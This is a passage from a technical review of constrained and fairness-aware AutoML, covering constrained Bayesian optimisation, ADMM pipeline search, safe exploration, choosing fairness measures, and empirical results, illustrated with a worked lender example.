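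A huge weight causes a different problem, because it makes the score jump sharply between configurations. With $w = 50$, configuration 31 scores 215.5 while the other two score 17 and 18. The surrogate, the statistical model behind Bayesian optimisation, often assumes that scores change smoothly. In *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014) tested a baseline that gave every violating configuration the worst possible value. It did much worse than their own method at tuning a model that finds topics in text, and they attribute this to the sharp jumps in the score.

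Neutatz and colleagues avoid choosing a weight. Their system, CAML, maximises

$$-\sum_i \Delta_i + \left[\sum_i \Delta_i = 0\right] \cdot \text{BA}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the distance by which a pipeline misses the $i$-th constraint, and the bracket is 1 if it misses none and 0 otherwise. BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each outcome. Every violating pipeline scores below zero and every acceptable one scores zero or more, so the search tries to meet the limits first and improves accuracy afterwards. The score still jumps at the limit, but CAML's surrogate models where the better and worse configurations lie, which makes it less sensitive to the size of a jump.

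Researchers still combine measures into one score. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026) puts three fairness measures and two performance measures into a single objective. If such an objective is a weighted sum, a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another, so a good total score doesn't show that a pipeline meets any particular limit.

### Returning a Pareto front

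A weighted sum can also miss the right pipeline. If the lender minimises overall error plus $w$ times minority error, configuration 88 beats configuration 31 only when $w$ is above 0.3 and beats configuration 140 only when $w$ is below 0.2, so no weight selects configuration 88.

A multi-objective search avoids this by returning the Pareto front, the configurations that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. All three of the lender's configurations are on it. A configuration with 18% overall error and 20% minority error would not be on the front, because configuration 88 is better on both. The front is useful when people haven't settled on a limit. The lender can see that going from configuration 31 to 88 lowers minority error by five points and raises overall error by 1.5 points, and then decide whether to accept the higher overall error.

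Pfisterer, Coors and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Automatic Machine Learning with AutoxgboostMC*, built an AutoML system of this kind around gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The user chooses the measures, looks at the trade-offs found so far, and can then direct the search to part of the front or change the search space. Each trial can yield several results, because after training a full model the system can, with little extra computation, score versions with fewer trees or a different decision threshold. It keeps those that belong on the front.

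Multi-objective search becomes harder to use as the number of measures grows. If the measures were statistically independent, 200 configurations would leave about six on the Pareto front with two measures and about 39 with four, and someone would still have to choose one. Some of the search also goes into configurations whose trade-offs nobody would accept. Pfisterer and colleagues recommend a constraint when only a threshold matters. For example, a model must fit on a phone, but making it even smaller has little value.

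Users should also check the formula behind each measure. Pfisterer and colleagues swap the standard definitions of equalized odds and equal opportunity, so a user who relied on the names would compare the wrong error rates.

### Learning the constraints during the search

Constrained Bayesian optimisation models the objective and each constraint separately. It fits one surrogate model to the overall errors measured so far, another to the minority errors, and one more for each further constraint, such as a limit on prediction time.

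The search must combine the surrogates' predictions to decide what to try next. Let $g_k(x)$ be the $k$-th constrained quantity, $\alpha_k$ its limit, and $f^*$ the lowest overall error among the configurations that meet every limit. A configuration that breaks a limit is useless to the lender, so its improvement counts as zero:

$$I(x) = \begin{cases} \max(f^* - f(x),\ 0) & \text{if } g_k(x) \le \alpha_k \text{ for every } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

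Nobody knows $f(x)$ or $g_k(x)$ before the trial, so the search uses the expected value of $I(x)$. If the surrogates' predictions are independent of each other, this expectation splits into a product:

$$\mathbb{E}[I(x)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(f^* - f(x),\ 0)\right] \times \prod_k P\left(g_k(x) \le \alpha_k\right)$$

Constrained expected improvement multiplies ordinary expected improvement by the probability that all the constraints hold. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts a normal distribution for each constrained metric at each configuration. If the prediction for the $k$-th metric has mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the probability that the metric stays within its upper limit $\alpha_k$ is $\Phi((\alpha_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

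Suppose the lender's search is choosing between two untried configurations, A and B. The majority's error is safely below its limit for both, and the surrogate for minority error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Configuration | Expected improvement | Predicted minority error | Probability of meeting the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 20.8% | 0.3 | 0.0060 |
| B | 0.012 | 18.1% | 0.9 | 0.0108 |

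Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would try A, but the constrained version tries B, measures both errors and refits the surrogates. If the new data raised A's probability above 0.54, A's score would exceed B's earlier score of 0.0108.

The product is an approximation here because minority errors are part of the overall error. The two tend to be low together, so the formula slightly undervalues both configurations. The effect is small because the minority is only a tenth of the applicants.

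*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2017) traces the formula to work by Schonlau and colleagues in 1998. Two groups developed it for machine learning in 2014. *Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints* (Gardner, Kusner and colleagues, 2014) concentrates on cases like the lender's, where checking a constraint takes as much computation as measuring the objective because both require a trained pipeline. Gelbart and colleagues also cover cases where one check takes less computation. They tuned a network to recognise handwritten digits, limiting it to fewer than a million weights. The hyperparameters determine the number of weights, so the search could check this limit without training anything. The search also had a second constraint, that training must not break down, which it could check only by training.

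### Splitting the search for whole pipelines

Gaussian processes work best with a few continuous settings. A pipeline search has many more, mixes continuous settings with whole numbers, and must also choose the algorithms themselves. Liu and colleagues had about 100 hyperparameters in their search space, but usually fewer than ten belonged to the algorithms in use at any one time. They split the problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard technique for breaking a large optimisation problem into smaller ones that take turns:

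1. Keep the algorithms fixed and tune their hyperparameters, treating whole numbers as continuous. Bayesian optimisation can do this.
2. Round the whole-number settings to permitted values.
3. Keep the hyperparameters fixed and choose an algorithm for each step of the pipeline. Liu and colleagues use a bandit method, which tries promising algorithms more often.
4. Update the multipliers, which penalise any remaining disagreement between the parts and any broken constraint. Then start again.

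ADMM turns each limit $g_k \le \alpha_k$ into an equation by adding a slack variable $u_k$, which takes up any room below the limit:

$$r_k = g_k - \alpha_k + u_k = 0, \qquad 0 \le u_k \le \alpha_k$$

Steps 1 and 3 then add $m_k r_k + \frac{\rho}{2} r_k^2$ to the loss for each constraint, where $m_k$ is the multiplier and $\rho$ is a fixed number. Step 4 replaces $m_k$ with $m_k + \rho r_k$. If the minority error is 23%, the slack is zero and $r_k$ is 0.03. With $\rho = 1$, the multiplier rises by 0.03 in every round until the error falls. ADMM therefore penalizes a violation more heavily the longer it lasts, whereas an ordinary penalty has a fixed weight.

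Liu and colleagues compared a constrained search with an unconstrained one on data from a competition to predict loan defaults. The constrained search limited both prediction time and the disparity between age groups. For the unconstrained search, they removed the pipelines that violated these limits afterwards. The constrained search found a larger share of acceptable pipelines, and its best acceptable pipeline was better. The advantage shrank as the limits became looser, so filtering afterwards may be enough for a mild requirement.

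Splitting the problem also saved time. On eight datasets, the split search with the bandit method was 4 to 153 times faster at reaching the best result that Bayesian optimisation found when searching everything at once. Without constraints like the lender's, the split search had the best average result on 15 of 30 datasets after an hour. Of two established AutoML systems, Auto-sklearn and TPOT, one led on six datasets and the other on eight, but the paper is inconsistent about which. Auto-sklearn also ran without two of its usual features. ADMM is proven to converge only for problems with certain smoothness or convexity properties, and AutoML problems lack these. A lender using it therefore has no guarantee that the search will find the best acceptable pipeline, or any acceptable one.

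### Learning from earlier searches

The methods above learn about the constraints from scratch in each search. Neutatz and colleagues designed CAML to use experience from earlier searches. It adapts the search settings to the constraints, choosing which of 302 hyperparameters to tune, how much data to hold out for validation, whether to combine several models, and whether to start training on small samples. For example, if training time is very limited, it makes sense to leave slow algorithms out of the search space.

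CAML does most of its work offline, before anyone uses it. It picks combinations of a dataset, a set of constraints and a set of search settings. For each combination, it runs the search ten times with the chosen settings and ten times with the defaults. A random forest, called the meta-model, learns from these runs to predict how often the chosen settings will outperform the defaults. CAML picks half of the combinations at random and half for which the meta-model's predictions are least certain. This process produced 6,915 training examples in two weeks. In another two weeks, CAML used the meta-model to collect 11,911 promising sets of search settings.

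In the online phase, the user supplies a dataset and constraints. CAML describes them with a list of numbers, such as the row count and the training time limit. A second version of the meta-model ranks the stored settings in about a second, and CAML runs the search with the best-ranked ones. If CAML combines models, it also checks the combination against the constraints.

The experiments tested limits on search time, training time, prediction time, pipeline size and equal opportunity. They compared CAML with TPOT and AutoGluon only under search time limits, because the other two systems did not support limits on the finished pipeline. The table shows average balanced accuracy across 39 datasets.

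| System | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML, adapted settings | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CAML, default settings | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Auto-Sklearn 2 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| AutoGluon | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| TPOT | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

CAML was clearly ahead in very short searches, but Auto-Sklearn 2 led from 30 minutes on, and AutoGluon also passed CAML by the end of the hour. CAML's offline phase covered only searches of up to five minutes. A lender that can let its search run overnight would gain little from this kind of adaptation. Newer versions of AutoGluon have also added foundation models.

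For limits on the finished pipeline, the team extended Auto-Sklearn 2 to handle constraints and added Spearmint, which uses Gelbart and colleagues' constrained Bayesian optimisation. The next table shows balanced accuracy after five minutes, with each limit set so that about 8% of randomly chosen pipelines met it.

| Limit | CAML, adapted | CAML, default | Auto-Sklearn 2 | Spearmint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
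| Pipeline size, 8,359 bytes | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Training time, 0.012 seconds | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Prediction time, 0.00102 seconds | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Equal opportunity, 0.994 out of 1 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

Even guessing gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, so averages near zero mean most runs found no acceptable pipeline. Spearmint's poor results suggest the formula in the previous section is not enough by itself when the search space is this large and the time this short.

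Adapting the settings helped much less with fairness than with training or prediction time. Neutatz and colleagues explain that fairness depends heavily on the data, but their meta-model had no information about the protected groups and was trained on few datasets that recorded them. The meta-model still learned some sensible rules. When data were missing and a fairness limit applied, it filled gaps with the median, never the average. It also included nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the majority decision among similar cases, in only about 20% of searches, compared with 72% without constraints.

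Another option is to build the fairness limit into the training of each model, which is the inner of AutoML's two loops. This remains difficult for neural networks. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares four practical algorithms and finds that none is guaranteed to solve the problem. The AutoML system would still have to check whether each trained network meets the limit.

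### When a trial can do damage

All these methods allow the search to try configurations that break the limits. That is harmless when the lender tests pipelines on old applications, but if the lender adjusts the approval threshold of its deployed pipeline, it decides real applications with every threshold it tries.

Safe Bayesian optimisation tries to avoid unsafe settings during the search as well as at the end. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the best-known method, SafeOpt, and tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting can hurt a patient. In its basic form, SafeOpt maximises an unknown function $f$ and tries only settings where $f$ stays above a threshold $h$. It starts from settings that people already know to be safe and repeats these steps:

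1. Use a Gaussian process to calculate a lower bound $\ell(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$ on $f$ at every setting.
2. Add a new setting $x'$ to the safe set if some safe setting $x$ satisfies $\ell(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h$. Here $d$ is the distance between the two settings, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which $f$ can change.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might help to enlarge the set. Try the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

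Suppose the lender now approves applicants who score at least 0.60. It is confident of earning at least \$80 per application at that threshold and must not fall below \$50. If moving the threshold by 0.01 changes this profit by at most \$10, the lender can safely try any threshold from 0.57 to 0.63. Each good result extends this range. SafeOpt finds the best setting it can reach through safe steps, so it would miss a better threshold at 0.40 if everything around 0.50 loses money.

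The safety guarantee needs a valid starting point, a correct value of $L$ and bounds that contain $f$. The bounds are the weakest part. SafeOpt calculates them as the predicted mean plus or minus $\beta$ standard deviations, and the correct $\beta$ depends on the function's norm, a combined measure of its size and roughness. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of replaced the correct $\beta$ with a convenient number such as 2 or 3. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with $\beta = 2$ on a function that suited its assumptions, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

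Using the correct formula requires an upper bound on the norm, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently cannot derive one from what they normally know about a system. The paper concludes that nobody can ensure methods like SafeOpt are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on this bound. Fiedler and colleagues offer a version whose safety depends on $L$ instead. $L$ is easier to interpret, but people must know it beforehand, because the trials needed to estimate it would also have to be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm from data and proves that the search is then safe with high probability. Any such proof has to assume something about the function, since a finite number of trials cannot rule out a sudden drop between two of them.

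### Noisy estimates and early scores

A search can only estimate whether a configuration meets its constraints. The lender measures minority error on 800 validation applicants, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A configuration with a true minority error of 21.5% therefore has about a 16% chance of appearing to meet the 20% limit. If the search tries many such configurations, some will probably pass by luck, so the selection effect applies to the constraint as well as to the objective.

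Noise also makes the constrained formula harder to apply, because it is no longer certain which past trials met the limits or what $f^*$ is. Gelbart and colleagues count a configuration as acceptable only if the surrogate gives it a high enough probability, such as 95%, of meeting each limit. If the lender judged a configuration only by that configuration's 800 results, a 95% threshold would require a measured minority error below about 18%. Letham and colleagues point out that under heavy noise this rule can make the search keep repeating one promising configuration until its probability passes the threshold. Their alternative draws many plausible sets of true values for the past trials, calculates the expected improvement for each set and takes the average. They used it at Facebook for dozens of optimisations based on live experiments.

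The lender also scores all 200 configurations on the same 800 people, a problem that live experiments mostly avoid. If those people happen to be easy to classify, every configuration looks better than it is. The lender can detect this only with new data, such as the calibration data, and not with repeated trials or a better surrogate.

Early scores add another source of error. CAML first trains each model on ten examples per outcome, then doubles the sample repeatedly, and drops a configuration that does worse than the median of earlier ones. Dropping pipelines early is safe for constraints such as training time and pipeline size, which only grow with more data, so a pipeline that already exceeds the limit will continue to exceed it. But group error rates can rise or fall as the sample grows. With 20 applications to learn from, only about two would come from the minority, and the resulting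 gap between groups is a poor predictor of the gap after training on 24,000. Neutatz and colleagues don't report how often early scores lead CAML to drop a pipeline that would have met a fairness limit.

Early stopping is even harder in a multi-objective search. Pfisterer and colleagues note that several stopping points may be Pareto-optimal, so the search has no single best time to stop training.

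### When no configuration meets the limits

Some requirements can't be met with the available data and search space. When no configuration seems acceptable, the method of Gelbart and colleagues ignores the objective and tries the configuration most likely to meet the constraints. This is a sensible way to look for a first acceptable pipeline, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. If 200 configurations drawn at random from the search space all fail, the lender can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of such draws would succeed. This simple calculation doesn't work for a guided search, because its trials aren't independent.

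The lender also has to make sure the software can return no configuration. A search with a penalised objective always has a best-scoring configuration, even if every configuration it tried breaks the limit. In that case people have to decide whether to collect more data on the minority, widen the search space, relax the requirement or keep the current process.

A search may also meet a strict limit with a useless pipeline. When Neutatz and colleagues required perfect equal opportunity, Auto-Sklearn 2 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.50 compared with 0.17 for Spearmint and 0.10 for CAML, because it fell back on classifiers that give everyone the same answer. A pipeline that refuses every applicant treats both groups identically, so a fairness limit needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy.

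### Requirements that scores cannot measure

Every method for unknown constraints needs a number that the search can calculate after each trial, but no test score can confirm differential privacy or a worst-case bound. The lender can restrict the search to differentially private training algorithms, but comparing 200 of their results on personal data also uses some of the privacy budget. For a worst-case bound, the lender has to build the property into the model or prove it afterwards.

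Robustness to distribution shift is also difficult because it is hard to measure. In 2019, Pfisterer and colleagues could measure how much a model's loss changes when they add a little noise to the inputs, but they knew of no proxy for robustness to a changed population. The lender can test its pipelines on a region or year left out of training and constrain the error there. The search will then favour pipelines that cope with that change, but the next one may be different.

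## Setting fairness requirements and what fairness-aware search achieves

Before a search can enforce a fairness limit, people have to choose which groups the limit covers, which measure of fairness it uses, how strict it is and which outcome the pipeline predicts. Each choice can change which pipeline the search selects. A poor choice, especially of the outcome, can make the limit useless even if the search enforces it perfectly.

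### Which groups to protect

Weerts and colleagues point out that teams often can't tell in advance which groups a system will fail, and that race and gender are social categories that are hard to measure. Privacy concerns may also stop a lender from recording them.

Groups also overlap. Suppose that half of the lender's majority applicants and half of its minority applicants are women, and that the selected pipeline has these error rates:

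| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 16% | 14% | 15% |
| Minority | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| All | 15.4% | 15.6% | 15.5% |

Every total meets the 20% limit, but the pipeline makes errors for 30% of minority women. The search can prevent this only if someone lists minority women as a separate group. But listing every combination soon creates very small groups. Three age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations, and some may contain too few applicants for a reliable estimate.

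### Which measure to use

Demographic parity compares groups' overall approval rates, while equalized odds compares those rates separately for repayers and defaulters. The two criteria conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group repays.

Suppose a lender has 100 majority applicants, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 minority applicants, of whom 60 would. Its pipeline approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. It approves 72 + 4 = 76 majority applicants and 54 + 8 = 62 minority applicants, a demographic parity gap of 14 percentage points. The lender could close the gap by approving 14 more minority applicants, but only six of those it rejected would repay, so at least eight of the 14 would default. If it approved those six and eight others, it would approve 100% of minority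 applicants who would repay and 40% of those who would default, compared with 90% and 20% in the majority, which violates equalized odds.

No cleverer pipeline can avoid this. Write $p_a$ for the share of group $a$ that repays, $t$ for the approval rate among repayers and $f$ for the approval rate among defaulters. If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the gap in approval rates is

$$\left[t p_1 + f(1 - p_1)\right] - \left[t p_2 + f(1 - p_2)\right] = (t - f)(p_1 - p_2)$$

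This is zero only if the base rates are equal or $t = f$, and a pipeline with $t = f$ can't tell repayers from defaulters. Even a perfect pipeline would approve 80 majority and 60 minority applicants and so fail demographic parity.

The choice between equalized odds and demographic parity depends partly on why the base rates differ. If the minority repaid less often because past lenders charged its members more, equalized odds still uses those repayment outcomes as the standard for future decisions. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates despite the difference in repayment, but the extra loans may go to people who can't repay them. Weerts and colleagues warn that enforcing parity without understanding the cause of the difference can harm the group it was meant to protect.

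An organisation can also satisfy either measure without helping the disadvantaged group. An employer can interview men and women at equal rates by inviting the least qualified women, who then don't get the job. A lender can equalise the rates of wrongful refusal by refusing more good applicants from the better-off group, which helps nobody.

### How strict to make the limit

A limit can apply to the difference between two rates or to their ratio, and a model can meet one kind of limit while failing the other. In the example above, the approval rates of 76% and 62% differ by 14 points, which would break a five-point limit. But their ratio is 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that the ratio of groups' selection rates should be at least 0.8. If the lender instead grants a product to 4% of one group and 2% of the other, the two-point difference is within the limit, but the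 ratio of 0.5 fails the four-fifths rule.

*Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2020) cites the four-fifths rule as a case where a fixed limit makes sense, because the law already defines what is acceptable. Weerts and colleagues disagree, noting that the rule covers only a narrow part of US labour law, that turning it into a fairness measure probably distorts it, and that European anti-discrimination law depends heavily on context. Passing a numerical limit therefore does not establish that a lender's pipeline is lawful.

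### Which outcome to predict

Choosing the wrong target to predict can be the most serious mistake. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

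A fairness constraint doesn't fix this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 20 of 100 white patients and 30 of 100 Black patients are severely ill, and that the only patients with high costs are 80% of the severely ill white patients and 40% of the severely ill Black patients. A pipeline that predicts high costs perfectly enrols 16 white and 12 Black patients. It satisfies equalized odds exactly, because equalized odds compares error rates in predicting high costs, and these are zero for both groups.

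Requiring demographic parity wouldn't solve the problem either, even though it doesn't use the cost column. With the same 28 places, the programme would enrol 14 patients from each group. Even if all of them were severely ill, it would reach 70% of the severely ill white patients and 47% of the severely ill Black patients. Someone would need a better measure of illness to work out the right shares, and could then train the pipeline on that measure directly. The search can't detect the problem from a table that records only costs.

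### Experiments up to 2023

Once people have made these choices, a search can often find a fairer pipeline with a modest loss of accuracy. Perrone and colleagues showed this with constrained Bayesian optimisation, using the same formula as the lender's search. They tuned random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and linear models on three standard datasets: Adult (US incomes), German Credit and COMPAS (reoffending). Each search started from five random configurations, and they averaged the results over ten repetitions.

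The constrained search found its best random forest on Adult five times faster than random search when the gap in positive predictions was limited to five points. In one run the paper shows in detail, ordinary Bayesian optimisation never found an acceptable model. Random search found one, but it was only about 76.3% accurate, no better than predicting the most common answer for everyone.

The team also compared a tuned linear model with methods designed for fairness. The table shows errors on validation data under a ten-point limit.

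| Method | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained search over an ordinary linear model | 17.5% | 19.6% | 30.7% |
| FERM, which builds the limit into training | 16.4% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| Zafar's method, which also does so | 18.7% | 27.2% | 41.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 23.7% | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| SMOTE, which rebalances the training data | 17.8% | 20.6% | 32.1% |

FERM did slightly better than the tuned models on all three datasets, although Weerts and colleagues describe the tuned models as comparable to or better than specialised ones. FERM's drawback is that it works only with certain models and one definition of fairness. Adversarial debiasing did no better on Adult than giving everyone the most common answer, which has an error of 23.7%.

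The settings that most affected fairness were those that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as maximum tree depth. Perrone and colleagues suggest that these settings make the model rely less on the protected characteristic. If they are too strict, however, the model gives everyone the same answer and is useless. Weerts and colleagues add that a heavily restricted model may fit only the majority. A lender that limits only the gap in approval rates should therefore also check each group's errors.

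Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, used a more realistic case with more than 500,000 bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. The bank wanted to catch as much fraud as possible while refusing fewer than 5% of legitimate applicants. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest rate of wrongful refusal in any age group by the highest, so 100% means equal rates.

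Their method, Fairband, starts many configurations on small samples and keeps the best. One of its rounds trains 81 configurations on about 1% of the training data, keeps a third of them, triples the data, and repeats until one remains. It ranks configurations by

$$\alpha \times \text{fraud caught} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{fairness}$$

An automatic version moves $\alpha$ towards whichever measure is lagging. This approach depends on early scores predicting later fairness reasonably well. Here the share of configurations on the Pareto front rose over the rounds, so the early scores were useful. The lender can't count on the same result, because 1% of its 24,000 training applications would include only about 24 from the minority.

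Compared with the same search without a fairness term, the automatic version raised the fairness measure from 35% to 74% on test data and lowered the share of fraud caught from 68% to 64%. One age group was wrongly refused at almost three times the rate of another under the ordinary search, and Fairband reduced that ratio to about 1.35. Cruz and colleagues estimate that the bank would approve 411 more legitimate older applicants a month. But if both pipelines use the full 5% allowance, the bank would also refuse about 411 more legitimate applicants of other ages.

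A third system, Fair-AutoML, tries to repair existing models. Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, tested it on 64 cases, pairing each of 16 models with four fairness measures. The search minimises a weighted sum of bias and error and raises the weight on bias for as long as it keeps finding good enough models. A repair counts as successful if it reduces bias and either improves accuracy or gives a better trade-off than a crude baseline, which replaces some of the model's answers with the most common one.

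Fair-AutoML repaired 60 cases, compared with 28 for the ordinary Auto-Sklearn and 44 for the best existing repair method. This slightly overstates its advantage, because Fair-AutoML had four versions, each targeting a different fairness measure, and the total counts a case if any version repaired it. Counting only the version that targeted the measure in question, the total is 58, based on the paper's detailed results. Some successful repairs also greatly reduced accuracy. On data about Titanic passengers, a random forest lost 10 to 13 points of accuracy and still counted as repaired.

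Searching over network architectures can also improve fairness. *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022) searched for face-recognition networks and their hyperparameters together, with accuracy and fairness as objectives. On CelebA and VGGFace2, the two most widely used face-identification datasets, the search found networks that beat other accurate architectures and existing bias-reduction methods on both objectives. Weerts and colleagues report that these networks' internal features made it harder to separate people by protected characteristics. In Pang and colleagues' study, searching for accuracy alone favoured networks that were easier to attack, so a search's objectives can matter as much as the architectures it can choose from.

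### Searching complete pipelines since 2025

Newer systems search more of the pipeline, including data preparation, and handle overlapping groups. *VirnyFlow* (Herasymuk, Protsiv and Stoyanovich, 2025) lets users choose and weight several objectives for any group or combination of groups. One available objective is stability, which measures how consistently 50 copies of a model, trained on different samples of the data, give the same person the same answer.

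The team compared VirnyFlow with auto-sklearn and Alpine Meadow, giving each system an hour per run. In one task, predicting who has public health insurance, the gap in positive predictions between racial groups was 17.7 points with auto-sklearn and 6.8 points with VirnyFlow. VirnyFlow's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was lower, at 0.596 compared with 0.633 for auto-sklearn. The other systems optimised only F1, so the comparison shows that adding a fairness objective has an effect, but not that VirnyFlow is better than other fairness-aware systems.

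Changing the weights showed the trade-offs between the goals. Reducing the gaps for sex and race together lowered F1 by about 0.11. Another setting lowered it by only 0.02 but left the racial gap about six points wider. A team that ran only one of these searches would not have known about the other option.

*HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) lets people restrict the search with written rules. A rule can require a step, forbid it or fix its order, for example by putting bias reduction before other data preparation. The system shows where rules conflict, and after each round it proposes new rules based on the pipelines it has tried. On German credit data, its proposed rules for accuracy required some preparation steps that its rules for equalized odds forbade. Pipelines that used those steps without bias reduction treated divorced or separated men unfairly.

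The HAMLET4Fairness experiment covered three datasets and groups defined by combinations of characteristics. For both fairness measures, at least one of the three versions of HAMLET4Fairness matched or beat an unrestricted search. Rules written in advance helped most in the first ten minutes. But the experiment automatically accepted proposed rules that passed a numerical threshold, so it didn't test whether people would make good decisions about which rules to accept.

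*Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* provides the most detailed evidence on complete pipelines. It compared two versions of the same search on three datasets, running each version 150 times per dataset. One version optimised only predictive performance, while the other gave performance a weight of 80% and fairness 20%. Fairness was measured as the average of three gaps: demographic parity, equalized odds and ABROCA, which compares how well the model separates the two outcomes in each group across all thresholds. The table shows how much each measure changed on held-out data when the search included fairness. A negative change in a gap is an improvement.

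| Measure | Adult | Credit card | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | −4.2% | −30.3% | −28.5% |
| Equalized odds gap | −1.4% | −25.6% | −13.3% |
| ABROCA | +7.6% | −3.8% | +5.1% |
| Share of positive cases found | −4.9% | −28.6% | −19.0% |

ABROCA got worse on two of the three datasets even though it was part of the objective, because improvements in the other gaps outweighed this change. On the credit card data, the share of positive cases found fell from 37% to 26%, a serious loss for many uses. The paper reports an average fairness gain of 14.5% and a performance loss of 9.4%, but a plain average of the changes in its main results gives 10.5% and 11.5%. The fairness-aware search also used about 36% less data and chose simpler models more often.

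On Adult, the equalized odds gap fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, where 1 is the largest possible gap. The measure compares the best-treated and worst-treated groups, where each group is a combination of age, race and sex. The smallest group makes up about 0.1% of the positive cases, or two or three people in each test set, so the model can easily find all of them or none. Weerts and colleagues note that measures based on the largest difference between groups tend to exaggerate disparities for this reason. The lender should check each group's size before blaming the pipeline for such a gap.

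### Whether fairness can be automated

Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness can't be automated, even though a search can optimise a fairness measure. Choosing the groups, measure and target requires judgements about history, law and who is harmed by mistakes. People's outcomes also depend on more than the pipeline's predictions. A judge may overrule a risk score, and a lender's decisions determine which applicants appear in its future data.

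Treating fairness as an optimisation problem can also hide better options. A city that uses machine learning to look for benefit fraud could instead use it to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. A court that wants to reduce false alarms in its predictions of reoffending could instead make them less harmful by sending people to a community programme rather than jail. Searching over pipelines won't reveal either option. Weerts and colleagues therefore prefer to call these systems "fairness-aware" rather than "fair", because users may otherwise trust the result too much.

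Weerts and colleagues also argue that standard datasets such as COMPAS have lost most of their real-world context, so a better score on them doesn't show that anyone would be treated more fairly. They refuse to endorse such benchmarks for claiming progress in fairness research. By that standard, most of the experiments above show that search can optimise fairness measures, and only the bank-account study comes close to showing a benefit to real applicants.

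The same authors also argue for using search, because people who tune a pipeline by hand see only a few of the available trade-offs. Cruz and colleagues trained 10,000 configurations on each of three datasets and found a wide range of fairness at every level of predictive performance. A team that looked only at performance could pick one of the less fair pipelines without knowing that a fairer one performed just as well. Search also lets a team try a different measure quickly when the people affected object to the first one.

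These arguments are compatible, because search can measure how much accuracy the lender must give up to narrow a gap but can't determine whether that gap is the right one to narrow. For the healthcare algorithm, search could have produced a full range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness in predicting costs, but they would all have been based on the wrong target. It is also unclear how much people benefit from seeing the trade-offs, because none of these experiments tested whether users chose better pipelines after seeing them.

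### Whether the gains last on fresh data

A search may find a pipeline that looks fair on the validation data partly by luck. The bank-account study is the best test of this because it reports both validation and test results, averaged over 15 runs.

| Search | Fairness, validation | Fairness, test | Fraud caught, validation | Fraud caught, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairband, automatic weight | 68.1% | 74.2% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
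| Fairband, equal weights | 76.0% | 81.3% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| Fair random search | 64.1% | 68.6% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| Hyperband, no fairness term | 32.3% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Random search, no fairness term | 42.2% | 45.0% | 67.8% | 68.1% |

The gains held on the test data, where Automatic Fairband led Hyperband by 39 points, compared with 36 on the validation data. Fairness was slightly higher on the test data for every search, including those that ignored it, so the test data were probably slightly easier in this respect. Because there were half a million applications, chance could have had little effect on the result.

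Results on smaller datasets are less reassuring. Perrone and colleagues report only validation results, and just 300 of the 1,000 people in German Credit were in the validation set. Even if half of those 300 were women and the model approved 70% of each sex, the measured gap would have a standard error of about five percentage points, as large as the strictest limit in the study. Giovanelli and colleagues report cross-validation scores from the search itself. VirnyFlow's search algorithm compares pipelines on the test part of a two-way split, and the paper's main text describes no third part, so its results may also be partly due to luck.

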